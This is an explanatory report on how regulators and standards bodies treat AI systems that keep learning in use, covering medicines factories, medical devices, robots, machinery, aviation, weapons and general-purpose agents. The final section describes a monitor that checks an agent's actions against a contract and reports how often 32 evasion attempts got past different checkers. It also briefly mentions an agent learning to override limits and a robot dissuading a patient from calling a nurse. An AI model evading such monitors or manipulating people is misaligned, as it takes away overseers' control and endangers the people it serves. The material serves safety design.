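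Under the draft, factories should also watch for distribution shift by monitoring the model's performance and checking whether new inputs still resemble those in the tests. For instance, a fading lamp could make cracks harder to see. A person would then replace the lamp or retrain the model, whereas a continual learner might adapt to the poor light without anyone finding out.

A strict rule makes more sense in a factory than in many hospitals. A factory can keep its lighting, materials and production speed nearly constant, while a hospital can't control which patients arrive, so a factory has less to gain from a system that learns during use. A factory's mistakes can also reach many patients before anyone notices. A line that fills 300 vials a minute produces 432,000 in a day. If the system gradually began to accept vials with finer cracks, the first sign might be infections in patients across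 several countries.

### Is a complete ban on learning too broad?

The draft makes no exception for learning systems whose possible behaviour is easy to test. For example, an AI system that inspects vials might correct for a fading lamp by adjusting image brightness by up to 5%. Engineers could test the model at both ends of that range and at many points in between. Read literally, the draft would exclude this system along with one that updates all its weights every night.

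It also makes no exception for a model that keeps learning but can only act within strict limits. Suppose the factory keeps its frozen inspection model and adds a second one that learns, and a vial goes on sale only if both accept it. Whatever the second model learns, it can't release a vial that the first would have rejected. In the worst case it rejects good vials, which wastes medicine and could cause a shortage. The factory could limit that harm too by switching the second model off if its rejection rate passes a set threshold.

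Comments on the draft have already made European regulators look at it again. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's page about its workshop, reports that a 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing technologies such as generative AI. On 30 June 2026, experts nominated by industry associations, academics and regulators were due to present evidence. The group drafting the annex planned to review the evidence in a closed session the next day.

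EMA asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how factories should validate them, and how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes. Some guardrails, such as the rule that both inspectors must accept a vial, work however the learner changes. But a second model trained to recognise the learner's mistakes would need new tests after each update, since the mistakes could change.

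EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient", and when the effort of building guardrails becomes so disproportionate that a factory should not use the system. It drew particular attention to areas where defects are hard to detect but have a high impact on patients.

The decision to release a batch after an unexplained fault may be one of those cases. Nobody can write a simple check for a wrong release, because the decision depends on judging records from the whole production process. A person could review the system's recommendation, but would have to repeat most of the work to find a subtle mistake. If the mistake came to light only when patients fell ill, neither a simple check nor a reviewer would have protected them much.

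EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. The ban on learning remains a proposal until the annex is published, which is planned for early 2027, according to minutes from June 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act falls between the draft annex and the FDA's plans. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever the provider substantially modifies the system. It also makes the exception in Recital 128 binding, so changes from learning don't require a new assessment if the provider predetermined them and recorded them in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

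The exception covers changes to both the system and its performance, so the provider has to foresee what the learning will do. This is feasible for an alarm threshold that moves within a fixed range, but much harder for an assistant that changes its weights after every conversation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the permitted changes. A provider might write that "accuracy may improve with experience" or give a numerical limit for every setting. Only the second description would let an assessor tell whether an update was outside the plan.

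Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This addresses the kind of error amplification that Adam and colleagues simulated, but their model learned only once a year, and people could have approved each version. A manufacturer might argue that Article 15(4) doesn't cover such periodic retraining, even though it can create the same loop.

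Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the relevant duties, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, including medical devices.

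Medical devices in the EU must also follow the Medical Device Regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change under that law and require another assessment. Because of the cost, manufacturers often sell static models. The reform would introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but only for changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply. European rules for devices would then be closer to the American ones, while the rules for medicines factories might remain much stricter.

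### China's stricter rule for devices

China's medical regulator, the NMPA, does not allow devices to keep learning during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The algorithm must be locked, so that identical inputs give the same results. The distinction between devices and factories therefore doesn't fully explain why the FDA and the draft annex differ.

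Manufacturers can release new versions, but they have to submit major changes for review. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major. A change that only adds training data counts as major if performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount.

This test has a weakness, because statistical significance depends on the number of patients. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would be significant if the manufacturer tested each version on 1,000 sick patients, but not if it tested each on 100. With the smaller test, the manufacturer could treat a harmful change as minor. The FDA's approach of agreeing on a minimum performance in advance is safer, provided the manufacturer must show with enough data that the new version meets it.

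### Which considerations the rules use

The rules rely on the four considerations to very different degrees.

| Rule | Predictability | Whether harm can be undone | How soon mistakes show | Firm limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | Manufacturers describe and test planned changes | Part of the general weighing of benefits and risks | Monitoring plans, but no minimum wait between updates | Intended use, and suggested boundaries for automatic updates |
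| Draft Annex 22 | Only frozen models with repeatable outputs | Not considered separately | Monitoring, but the ban doesn't depend on the delay | No exception for learners within firm limits |
| EU AI Act | Providers determine changes in advance | Not part of the two articles | Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, but not delay itself | Limits only if the provider includes them in its description |

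All three rely mainly on predictability. Under the FDA's rules and the AI Act, the test is whether the manufacturer can describe a change in advance. The draft annex doesn't need this test because it accepts only models that don't change during use. These approaches work well for approved retraining, because someone can compare the new version with the description before patients depend on it.

The ban in the draft annex applies according to how severe the harm could be, regardless of whether it can be reversed. A cracked vial is a matter of patient safety whether it is still in the warehouse or a nurse has already used it, but a recall can deal with it only while it is in the warehouse. If a factory held each batch until an independent test had confirmed its quality, mistakes by an AI system that keeps learning would be much easier to correct, yet the draft would still forbid the system.

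The FDA comes closer to considering reversibility. It asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning a device to an earlier version, although a rollback can't help patients who have already received the wrong treatment.

The largest gap concerns feedback delay. The FDA asks how often a device will update and how the manufacturer will monitor it, but its guidance doesn't link the two, so a plan could propose monthly updates to a model whose mistakes take a year to appear. Reviewers might reject that plan after weighing the risks, but the guidance doesn't require each version to wait for the results of the last one.

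## What do the safety rules for robots, machinery and aircraft require?

Engineers who design machines rely more on firm limits than regulators of medical devices and medicines do, who rely mainly on predicting how a system will change. The engineers separate the software that does the job from the machine's safety functions, which protect people when that software goes wrong. In a bread slicer, a controller decides how fast the blades run, but a switch cuts the power as soon as somebody opens the cover. The controller could contain a bug, or learn a new way to slice, without exposing anyone's fingers to moving blades.

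The Simplex architecture and control barrier functions are based on the same idea, which machine builders have turned into detailed rules. The part of the system that learns must not be able to change a safety function's settings, switch it off or delay it. Engineers also set a maximum failure rate for each safety function, and that maximum is lower where a failure would do more harm.

### Robots that work near people

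In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the work cells that companies build around it. The new edition also includes limits for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the working group, as saying that safety standards had to keep pace with automation.

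One way to protect a worker is to stop the robot before the two can meet. In simplified form, the safety controller has to start a stop when the distance between them falls to

*S* = *w*(*r* + *b*) + *vr* + *d* + *m*.

Here *w* is the worker's walking speed, *v* is the robot's speed, *r* is the time the controller takes to react, and *b* is the time the robot takes to brake. *d* is the distance the robot travels while braking, and *m* is a margin for sensor errors and an outstretched hand.

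Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres,

*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

If the robot learns to work twice as fast and brakes just as hard, it needs 0.8 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop, and *S* rises to about 2.6 metres. If the controller still triggered the stop at 1.3 metres, the robot would be moving at more than 1 metre a second when it hit the worker.

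A learning robot could also change the loads it carries. If it starts picking up heavier parts and can brake only half as hard, the distance *S* rises to about 2.1 metres even at the original speed. The safety controller therefore has to enforce the speed and load that engineers assumed, or measure both and adjust the distance. Within those limits, the robot can learn any movement.

The other way is to allow contact but keep it gentle. ISO/TS 15066 limits both force and pressure, and its force limits are lower for the face than for the thigh. The pressure limits matter because a robot can learn to hold a tool differently, which can raise the pressure even if the force stays the same. A push of 50 newtons gives a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre through a rounded surface of 1 square centimetre, but 5,000 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of 1 square millimetre.

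ISO 10218 excludes many robots, including medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, such as mobile helpers, exoskeletons and machines that carry people. A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so its designers can't rely mainly on distance for protection and have to make contact safe. They also have to consider hazards from the robot's wrong decisions. The people nearby may be frail, untrained or very young, so a robot that keeps learning encounters more varied behaviour than it would in a factory.

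### What a machine may learn

The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) covers machines that learn within specified limits, but not machines designed to act beyond those limits or safety functions that use AI. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) discuss the report's examples and add some of their own. They work for two German workplace safety bodies, and they judged each machine by the EU's earlier machinery law.

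| Machine | What it learns | What stays fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that loads pallets | Where to put each part | Limits on size and weight | No effect on safety |
| Laser cutter | How to free parts that stick | Guards around the cutting table | No effect on safety |
| Warning system on a machine tool | How to recognise people in the danger zone | Guards and sensors that are already sufficient | Acceptable |
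| Driverless vehicle A | Its routes | Protective sensors and programmed speed control | Acceptable |
| Driverless vehicle B | Its routes and its speed | Protective sensors | Not acceptable at present |

The two vehicles differ only in their speed control. Vehicle B might not create any new hazard, but its speed control keeps learning and nobody can explain its decisions, so engineers have no proven way to assess the risk. Mattiuzzo and colleagues would accept Vehicle B if engineers had a recognised method for developing and checking such software, the software reached the required reliability, and a check after each learning step confirmed that the vehicle was still within its limits. The last condition means testing every update, which takes a very large number of trials if failures must be rare.

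Even in the first two machines, learning can affect safety, because it can change how often the safety functions have to act. Suppose the switch on the laser cutter's guard fails once in 100,000 openings. If workers open the guard 10 times a day, they can expect one failure in about 27 years. If the cutter learns a faster method that jams more often, and workers have to open the guard 100 times a day, they can expect one in less than three years. Mattiuzzo and colleagues therefore want the risk assessment to set a maximum for how often the safety functions have to act, which the learned method must not exceed.

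Their verdict on the warning system leaves out its effect on the workers. If workers come to rely on the warnings and stop checking for hazards themselves, a bad update could put them in more danger than if they had never had the system.

International standards for AI within safety functions are less developed. A technical report, TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and also discusses using AI to design safety functions. A successor, TS 22440, has the same scope, and its part on examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety software, the draft of a new general standard on machine risks, EN ISO 12100, also includes the contents of ISO/TR 22100-5.

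### A robot that learns on the factory floor

In November 2025, the Shanghai company AgiBot (2025) announced that it had deployed a reinforcement learning system on a pilot production line with Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer. It called this the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes the robots' work as complex assembly. AgiBot says the robots can learn a new skill within tens of minutes and then keep up their performance (Payne, *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, 2025). The company wants to replace much of the tuning and special tooling that factories need when they change products.

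In a factory that follows ISO 10218, robots that keep learning may change how they carry out an assembly task, but the emergency stop, the speed limit near people and the workspace boundary would have to stay outside the learning system's control.

It also matters whether a robot stops learning before it returns to work. If it practises for half an hour and then keeps the skill fixed, people can test the result before production restarts, and the practice would count as approved retraining. If it keeps adjusting while it works, nobody tests each change, and the factory depends on the fixed limits, which matter more when people stand nearby. AgiBot (2026) announced in April that several of its G2 robots were working alongside human operators on Longcheer's tablet production lines.

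### The EU's Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It allows machines to learn but limits what the learning can do. These are the main requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour":

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
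- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This also applies while the machine is learning.
- Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the records must last for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Suppose a robot arm polishes car doors inside a marked cell. The rule would let it learn a better path or a lighter touch, but not reach outside the cell to pick up a fallen door. The rule works well here because the manufacturer can define the task and the space narrowly. For a household robot whose defined task is "tidying the home", almost any action would be within the limits.

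The record-keeping rules could also leave gaps. Manufacturers have to keep a log of uploaded versions of safety software for five years, but it isn't clear that a machine changing its own weights counts as an upload. An investigator might therefore have a record of a bad decision but not the version of the software that made it. Manufacturers could solve this by saving a copy of the weights with each update.

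Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess the risks from any evolution of the machine that it intends and can foresee. If somebody later changes the machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures, that person has to have the machine assessed again. Lawmakers evidently wrote this second requirement with human modifiers in mind, so it would apply to nobody if the machine changed itself. In that case, though, the manufacturer would probably already have broken the rule against hazardous changes.

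Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to check products) must assess any safety function that is self-evolving and uses machine learning. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers cannot avoid this assessment. The regulation is still more permissive than the draft Annex 22 for medicines factories, because even a safety function may learn if the manufacturer can show that its changes won't create hazards. That would be very hard to show for a neural network that retrains itself.

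Reversibility is a formal criterion here, unlike in the medical rules. When the Commission decides which types of machine need stricter assessment, it has to consider how severe an injury could be, how far it could be reversed, how many people could be hurt and whether they could avoid the harm. It doesn't have to consider how long a mistake would stay hidden.

Until July 2026, lawmakers expected the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rule on feedback loops in learning systems should therefore reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation, up to 18 months after that regulation's other rules start to apply.

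### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and experts disagree about whether the term covers a model that engineers trained and then froze. For example, a saw might have a camera that recognises hands near the blade, using a neural network that learned from thousands of photographs but no longer changes.

Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that the term covers this camera because the risk comes from behaviour a system has learned, whether or not it is still learning. The regulation's preamble gives this view some support. In recital 54, the European Union justifies independent assessment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen neural network has both properties.

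The wording fits the narrower reading better. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and the saw's camera can't do either once it is in use. The regulation also mentions machine learning separately from self-evolving behaviour, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats them as distinct properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the regulation wouldn't need both terms. But the exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which doesn't describe a neural network well.

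In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts writing the official guide. By November, the group had still not fully approved the guide's text on these functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide won't be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide.

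The dispute may make little difference to the saw's camera at first. Devices that detect people are on a second list in the regulation, and their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by fully applying official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. As of April 2026, the existing standards covered AI only partly. The dispute matters more for learned safety functions that aren't on that list. It doesn't affect safety functions that keep learning in use, because those count as self-evolving on either reading.

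### Why aviation starts with frozen models

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the first standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. According to their slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The first edition covers only models that engineers train on examples with known right answers (supervised learning) and then freeze.

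Aircraft certification explains both restrictions. Engineers traditionally write down what each piece of software must do and then show that the code does it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that machine learning infers complex functions from data. With supervised learning, engineers can at least compare the model's answers with known correct ones, such as whether a photograph shows a runway. Reinforcement learning has no such correct answers to compare against, because whether an action was good depends on what happens later in the flight.

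Freezing the model ensures that the aircraft in service matches the one the authorities approved. This is especially important because testing alone can't practically show that an aircraft is reliable enough. For large airliners, a failure that could cause a crash has to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 100 years of flying by 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore have to analyse the design as well as test it, and each update to a model that keeps learning could invalidate that analysis.

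EUROCAE plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has also started with systems that stop learning before approval, the only kind its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers. In November 2025 it put forward its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. The July 2026 amendment requires future EU aviation rules for AI safety components to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

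### The X-15 accident

Aircraft that adjust their own controls are much older than these standards. Air pressed on the control surfaces of the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, with almost no force at the top of a flight and with up to 1,889 pounds per square foot lower down, according to NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*. A small tail movement did almost nothing in thin air but could turn the plane sharply in thick air.

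One of the three X-15s therefore had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96. It changed its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. The controller raised the gain until the surfaces began to tremble slightly, then lowered it a little. It carried nothing over to the next flight, so it was not a continual learner in the sense used here.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying this plane when an electrical disturbance from an experiment on board affected its guidance and control systems. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concludes that electrical, control and instrument failures disturbed the plane's motion and influenced Adams's decisions, and that the design of the pilot's displays and controls contributed to the accident. A controller on the ground told Adams that he was a little high but in good shape. Thirty-six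 seconds later, Adams reported that he was in a spin. The plane was at about 230,000 feet, travelling at nearly five times the speed of sound.

After three turns, the plane came out of the spin and went into an upside-down dive. About seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth, and it failed to lower its gain as the air thickened. The growing forces broke the plane apart, and Adams died.

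According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the electrical fault started the accident and the self-adjusting controller contributed to it. The controller contributed mostly after the spin, when it took away what may have been the last chance to recover. Its method assumed that the control surfaces could move fast enough to follow its commands, but engineers had already had trouble with their limited speed before the plane flew. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That record covers few vehicles, so it is weak evidence of how safe such controllers are in general.

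### Learning flight control after the X-15

Researchers responded by looking for adaptive controllers they could prove stable. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the plane's behaviour in a detailed simulation and then designed an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. As with other guards, the proof covers only the conditions in the model.

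In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 during flight. Engineers simulated failures such as a jammed tail surface to see whether the network could help the pilot keep control. The pilot could switch back to a conventional controller, and the tests took place at altitudes and speeds that left room to recover, which an airliner carrying passengers would not always have.

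NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket for missions to the Moon, uses some of the X-15's ideas more cautiously. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies that controller's gain by a factor that must stay between fixed limits. The range has to be narrow enough that every value in it is safe, which also limits how large a failure the adaptation can correct.

### Where separate safety functions fall short

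Stopping a crane doesn't make it safe if its load is hanging over a street. Like an aircraft, it needs a fallback that can continue part of the task. The fallback needs its own working sensors and controls, because a fault that misleads the learning system may also disable a fallback that uses the same ones.

Some tasks require actions that a safety limit would forbid. A robot that slices bread has to press a sharp edge hard enough to cut skin. Engineers can keep people 1.3 metres away from it in a factory, but if they required the same distance in a small kitchen, the robot could hardly ever work. A surgical robot has to cut the patient, so no general limit on contact can distinguish a good incision from a bad one.

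The safety function may also have to recognise something that only a learned system can detect. A light beam can detect that something has crossed a line, but it can't distinguish a worker from a box. If the machine has to keep moving past boxes, engineers may need a trained camera system. They can freeze that system while the rest of the machine learns, but they still have to show that it rarely misses a person.

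Harm without physical contact is the hardest to limit in this way. One example in ISO/TR 22100-5 is a crop sprayer that learns to recognise weeds and has a sealed cab to protect the driver. The cab protects the driver whatever the sprayer learns, but it doesn't keep herbicide out of a stream at the edge of the field. For that, engineers could add a valve that caps the amount of herbicide per hectare and a map of places where the sprayer must shut off. But a care robot could learn to talk an anxious patient out of calling a nurse while obeying every limit on speed, force and distance.

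## How can the criteria be combined to judge a task?

The procedure below uses all four criteria, whereas existing rules for medicines and machines rely heavily on one or two of them. No regulator or standards body has adopted this proposal.

1. Compare the learner with a frozen or periodically retrained system. If that system would do nearly as well, switch learning off.
2. List the permanent harms the learner could cause. If there are none, or a bounding guarantee excludes them, permit learning inside the guarantee, provided the remaining harms pass step 3.
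3. Check that people can repair the remaining harms, and that the number of cases affected before a correction is tolerable. If so, permit learning and keep a saved version to roll back to.
4. Otherwise, the task is off limits while learning is switched on.

"Off limits" here means a ban on learning, not a complete ban on the system.

If a learner could cause permanent harm and no guarantee rules that harm out, the task fails at step 2, even if engineers can easily roll the system back. Predictability has no step of its own because it matters in two places. If engineers can test every setting a narrow learner could reach, those tests can support a bounding guarantee. For other learners, a forecast of drift helps people estimate how many cases a fault would affect.

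Somebody also has to decide what counts as "nearly as well". The maker has the data and profits from the sale, so it should have to prove that learning adds something. The guarantee can allow some harm. A reasonable ceiling is the rate at which the best system without learning causes the same harm.

### Why not add up a score?

A regulator could instead give each task up to 10 points for each consideration, with 10 as the safest, and add up the points. Suppose one learner sets anaesthetic doses with no upper limit. Another inspects vials after a frozen model has checked them, and can only reject vials that the frozen model accepted.

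| Consideration | Anaesthetic doses | Vial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 9 | 1 |
| Whether harm can be undone | 0 | 5 |
| How soon mistakes show | 10 | 2 |
| Firm limits | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 |

The dosing system ranks above the vial inspector, even though its first mistake could kill a patient. Fast feedback can protect only later patients. The limit on the vial inspector holds whatever the system learns, so its behaviour doesn't need to be predictable.

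Giving firm limits more weight would correct this result. If they counted three times, the totals would be 19 and 38. But the regulator would be choosing the weight to match its existing judgement about which task was safer.

There is still a case for scoring. Ordered steps can lead to opposite verdicts on two systems that barely differ, and they don't help a regulator with 500 applications decide which to examine first. They might also rule out a system that would save more people than it harmed. Suppose a learner that helps diagnose strokes would save 50 more lives a year than the best retrained system, while its mistakes caused no more than two deaths. Adding up these effects gives a net gain of at least 48 lives.

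The procedure can allow that system too, because a guarantee can be a stated rate. If good evidence supports the limit of two deaths, the regulator can accept it. If nobody can justify any limit, the calculation has no reliable number to subtract. The procedure will then exclude some learners that would have turned out to be safe, and some patients will lose the benefit. Scores are still useful for deciding what to inspect first and, in step 3, for comparing repairable losses of time and money with the benefits.

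### Seven tasks

The table shows the steps applied to seven tasks. It includes answers to all three questions, even where the first would be enough to reach a verdict, so that readers can see whether the verdict would change if learning turned out to be more valuable than expected.

| Task | Would retraining do nearly as well? | Are permanent harms excluded? | Can people repair the rest in time? | Verdict |
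|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Unclear | Yes, for code that can't expose private data or control equipment | Yes, within hours | Permit with rollback |
| Ride matching | Unclear | Yes, if checks on drivers stay outside the learner | Yes, mostly lost time and fares | Permit with rollback |
| Insulin dosing | No, needs differ between people | Only up to a stated rate | Mostly, if the user notices | Permit for narrow learners |
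| Hospital alerts | Probably | No, if the learner can suppress a warning | No, outcomes are slow and treatment alters them | Switch learning off |
| Lending | Yes, defaults take a year to appear | Not fully | No, rejected applicants leave no outcome | Switch learning off |
| Releasing medicine batches | Yes, conditions are stable | No | No | Off limits |
| Flight control | Yes, in ordinary flight | Only within a tested range | No | Off limits for lasting changes |

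**Code completion** can do more harm than it seems to, because a programmer may accept a suggestion with a security flaw that later exposes medical records. Human review doesn't guarantee a limit on that harm, and a frozen scanner catches only the flaws it was built to find. The same tool could therefore meet the criteria for a game prototype but not for a hospital database. Cursor Tab's results don't settle the first question, because they compare the new model only with its predecessor.

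**Ride matching** can harm people in ways its reward doesn't measure. A learner like Lyft's might learn that trips from one district tend to end where fares are scarce, and send fewer cars to that district. Average earnings would rise, but riders in the district would wait longer. The company could set a fixed limit, such as an average wait at most five minutes longer than the city's, and switch to a frozen dispatcher in any district that exceeds it.

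**Insulin dosing** passes only if a regulator sets an acceptable rate of harm. A dose that suits a large breakfast is dangerous if the user skips breakfast, so no fixed cap on doses can be both useful and always harmless. A regulator could instead require that severe episodes of low glucose be no more common than with ordinary treatment. The iLet trial was too small to check this. Researchers would need about 470 person-years in each group to distinguish the rates it recorded, and the trial had about 55 with the device and 27 without it. Larger studies could test whether a pump that adjusts a few settings meets the requirement, but they couldn't do so for a general-purpose model that might change its dosing in unlimited ways.

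**Hospital alerts** could pass with a different design, in which the hospital keeps its frozen alert and lets a learner add warnings but never cancel them. Patients would still get every warning the frozen alert gives. A cap on added warnings, such as four a day on top of the frozen alert's 20, would limit the extra work. Nurses might still pay less attention to every warning, so the hospital would have to check how they respond.

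**Lending** systems have more reason to keep learning during a recession, when borrowers' circumstances change quickly. But a system that learns from defaults must wait for them to happen, while the bank's staff can tighten its lending rules as soon as they see the economic news.

Releasing medicine batches stays off limits even if the factory tests a sample from each batch. Suppose 1 in 1,000 vials is contaminated. A test of 20 vials misses the contamination 98% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 vials, all of which the test destroys. Holding a batch for testing therefore lets the factory reverse a wrong release decision only if the defect is common.

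In **flight control**, a system that adapts to damage and resets after each flight isn't a continual learner. One that adapted over months to a stiffening rudder might hide the fault from mechanics. Instead of relying on the system to keep adapting, mechanics could read the flight records, repair the rudder and approve any software change on the ground.

### Weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended a treaty that prohibits such weapons if people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain their effects.

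The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal argument. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, so they have to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. They can't do that if machine learning changes how the weapon works after activation. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand or predict is like firing blind.

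The proposed treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, area and duration, allow them only where no civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can switch them off.

The four steps give almost the same answer for a weapon that keeps learning in deployment. The best argument for such a weapon is that an enemy may change tactics within hours, faster than an army can retrain and test its software. But a mistaken strike can kill, so the weapon fails the criteria without a bounding guarantee. Limiting where and for how long it operates doesn't protect civilians inside that area.

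The four steps and the ICRC's rule could give different answers for a warship that defends itself against missiles far from any civilians. The four steps might permit learning if a fixed component prevented the ship from firing at anything but missiles, but the ICRC would still require the weapon to be predictable. Its stricter rule suits war better, because an enemy can hack or deceive a weapon, so limits that hold in a factory may fail under attack.

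The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The United States prefers voluntary guidelines (*US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, IBTimes UK, 2026). It argues that a binding treaty would give adversaries who ignored it an advantage (*Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant*, Developpez.com, 2026).

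That argument has some force for learning weapons, because a government could show inspectors frozen software and switch learning on later. It is weaker for unpredictable weapons, since a weapon that its commander can't predict also endangers that commander's troops. The ICRC points out that states have banned weapons, such as blinding lasers, before they were widely used.

The latest UN talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of such rules and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). But the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News,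 2026) reports that the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text became weaker. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the next two years should clarify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. Weapons that learn after activation will test that distinction.

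### Agents that do many tasks

A general-purpose agent might sort a company's invoices in the morning and shortlist job applicants in the afternoon. The company could let it learn from invoices, where mistakes are easy to reverse, but not from hiring. Suppose the agent stores the note "incomplete paperwork usually means trouble" after dealing with several bad suppliers. In the afternoon, it may reject a refugee whose school certificates are missing.

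The experiments with insecure code, harmless tasks and copied cheats give reason to expect such effects, since what the models learned in one task often carried over to others. The agent therefore has to pause learning during the forbidden task and also do that task without what it learned elsewhere, either with its memory switched off or as a frozen copy.

A company could limit the agent's tasks, its permissions or what it may learn.

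| Limit | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A learning agent may not shortlist applicants | Covers harms that no computer can check | Somebody has to recognise the task |
| Permissions | The agent can't open applicants' files | Holds whatever the agent learns, if the check works | Doesn't prevent misuse of permitted actions |
| Learning | The agent may store suppliers' addresses but no general rules | People can inspect small, simple changes | Hard to define for a general-purpose model |

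In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose limiting an agent's permissions but not its learning. Before a robot or other physical agent starts work, its operator fixes a machine-readable contract that states what the agent is for, what it may do and who may update it. A separate program checks the effects of every action against this contract. The agent can learn new skills by itself as long as their effects stay within its permissions. Only the operator can widen those permissions, by signing a change that goes on a public record.

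For example, a robot may learn to grip lower because a glass shelf bends. If it turns that experience into the rule "override grip limits when uncertain", it may keep the rule in memory, but the checking program will block any grip that exceeds those limits.

Qin and colleagues tested several checking programs in a software environment, using 32 attempts to get around them. A program that looked only at the names of actions let 75% of the attempts through. Searching for suspicious text let 50% through, and checking file paths let 25% through. A program that traced what each action touched stopped all 32.

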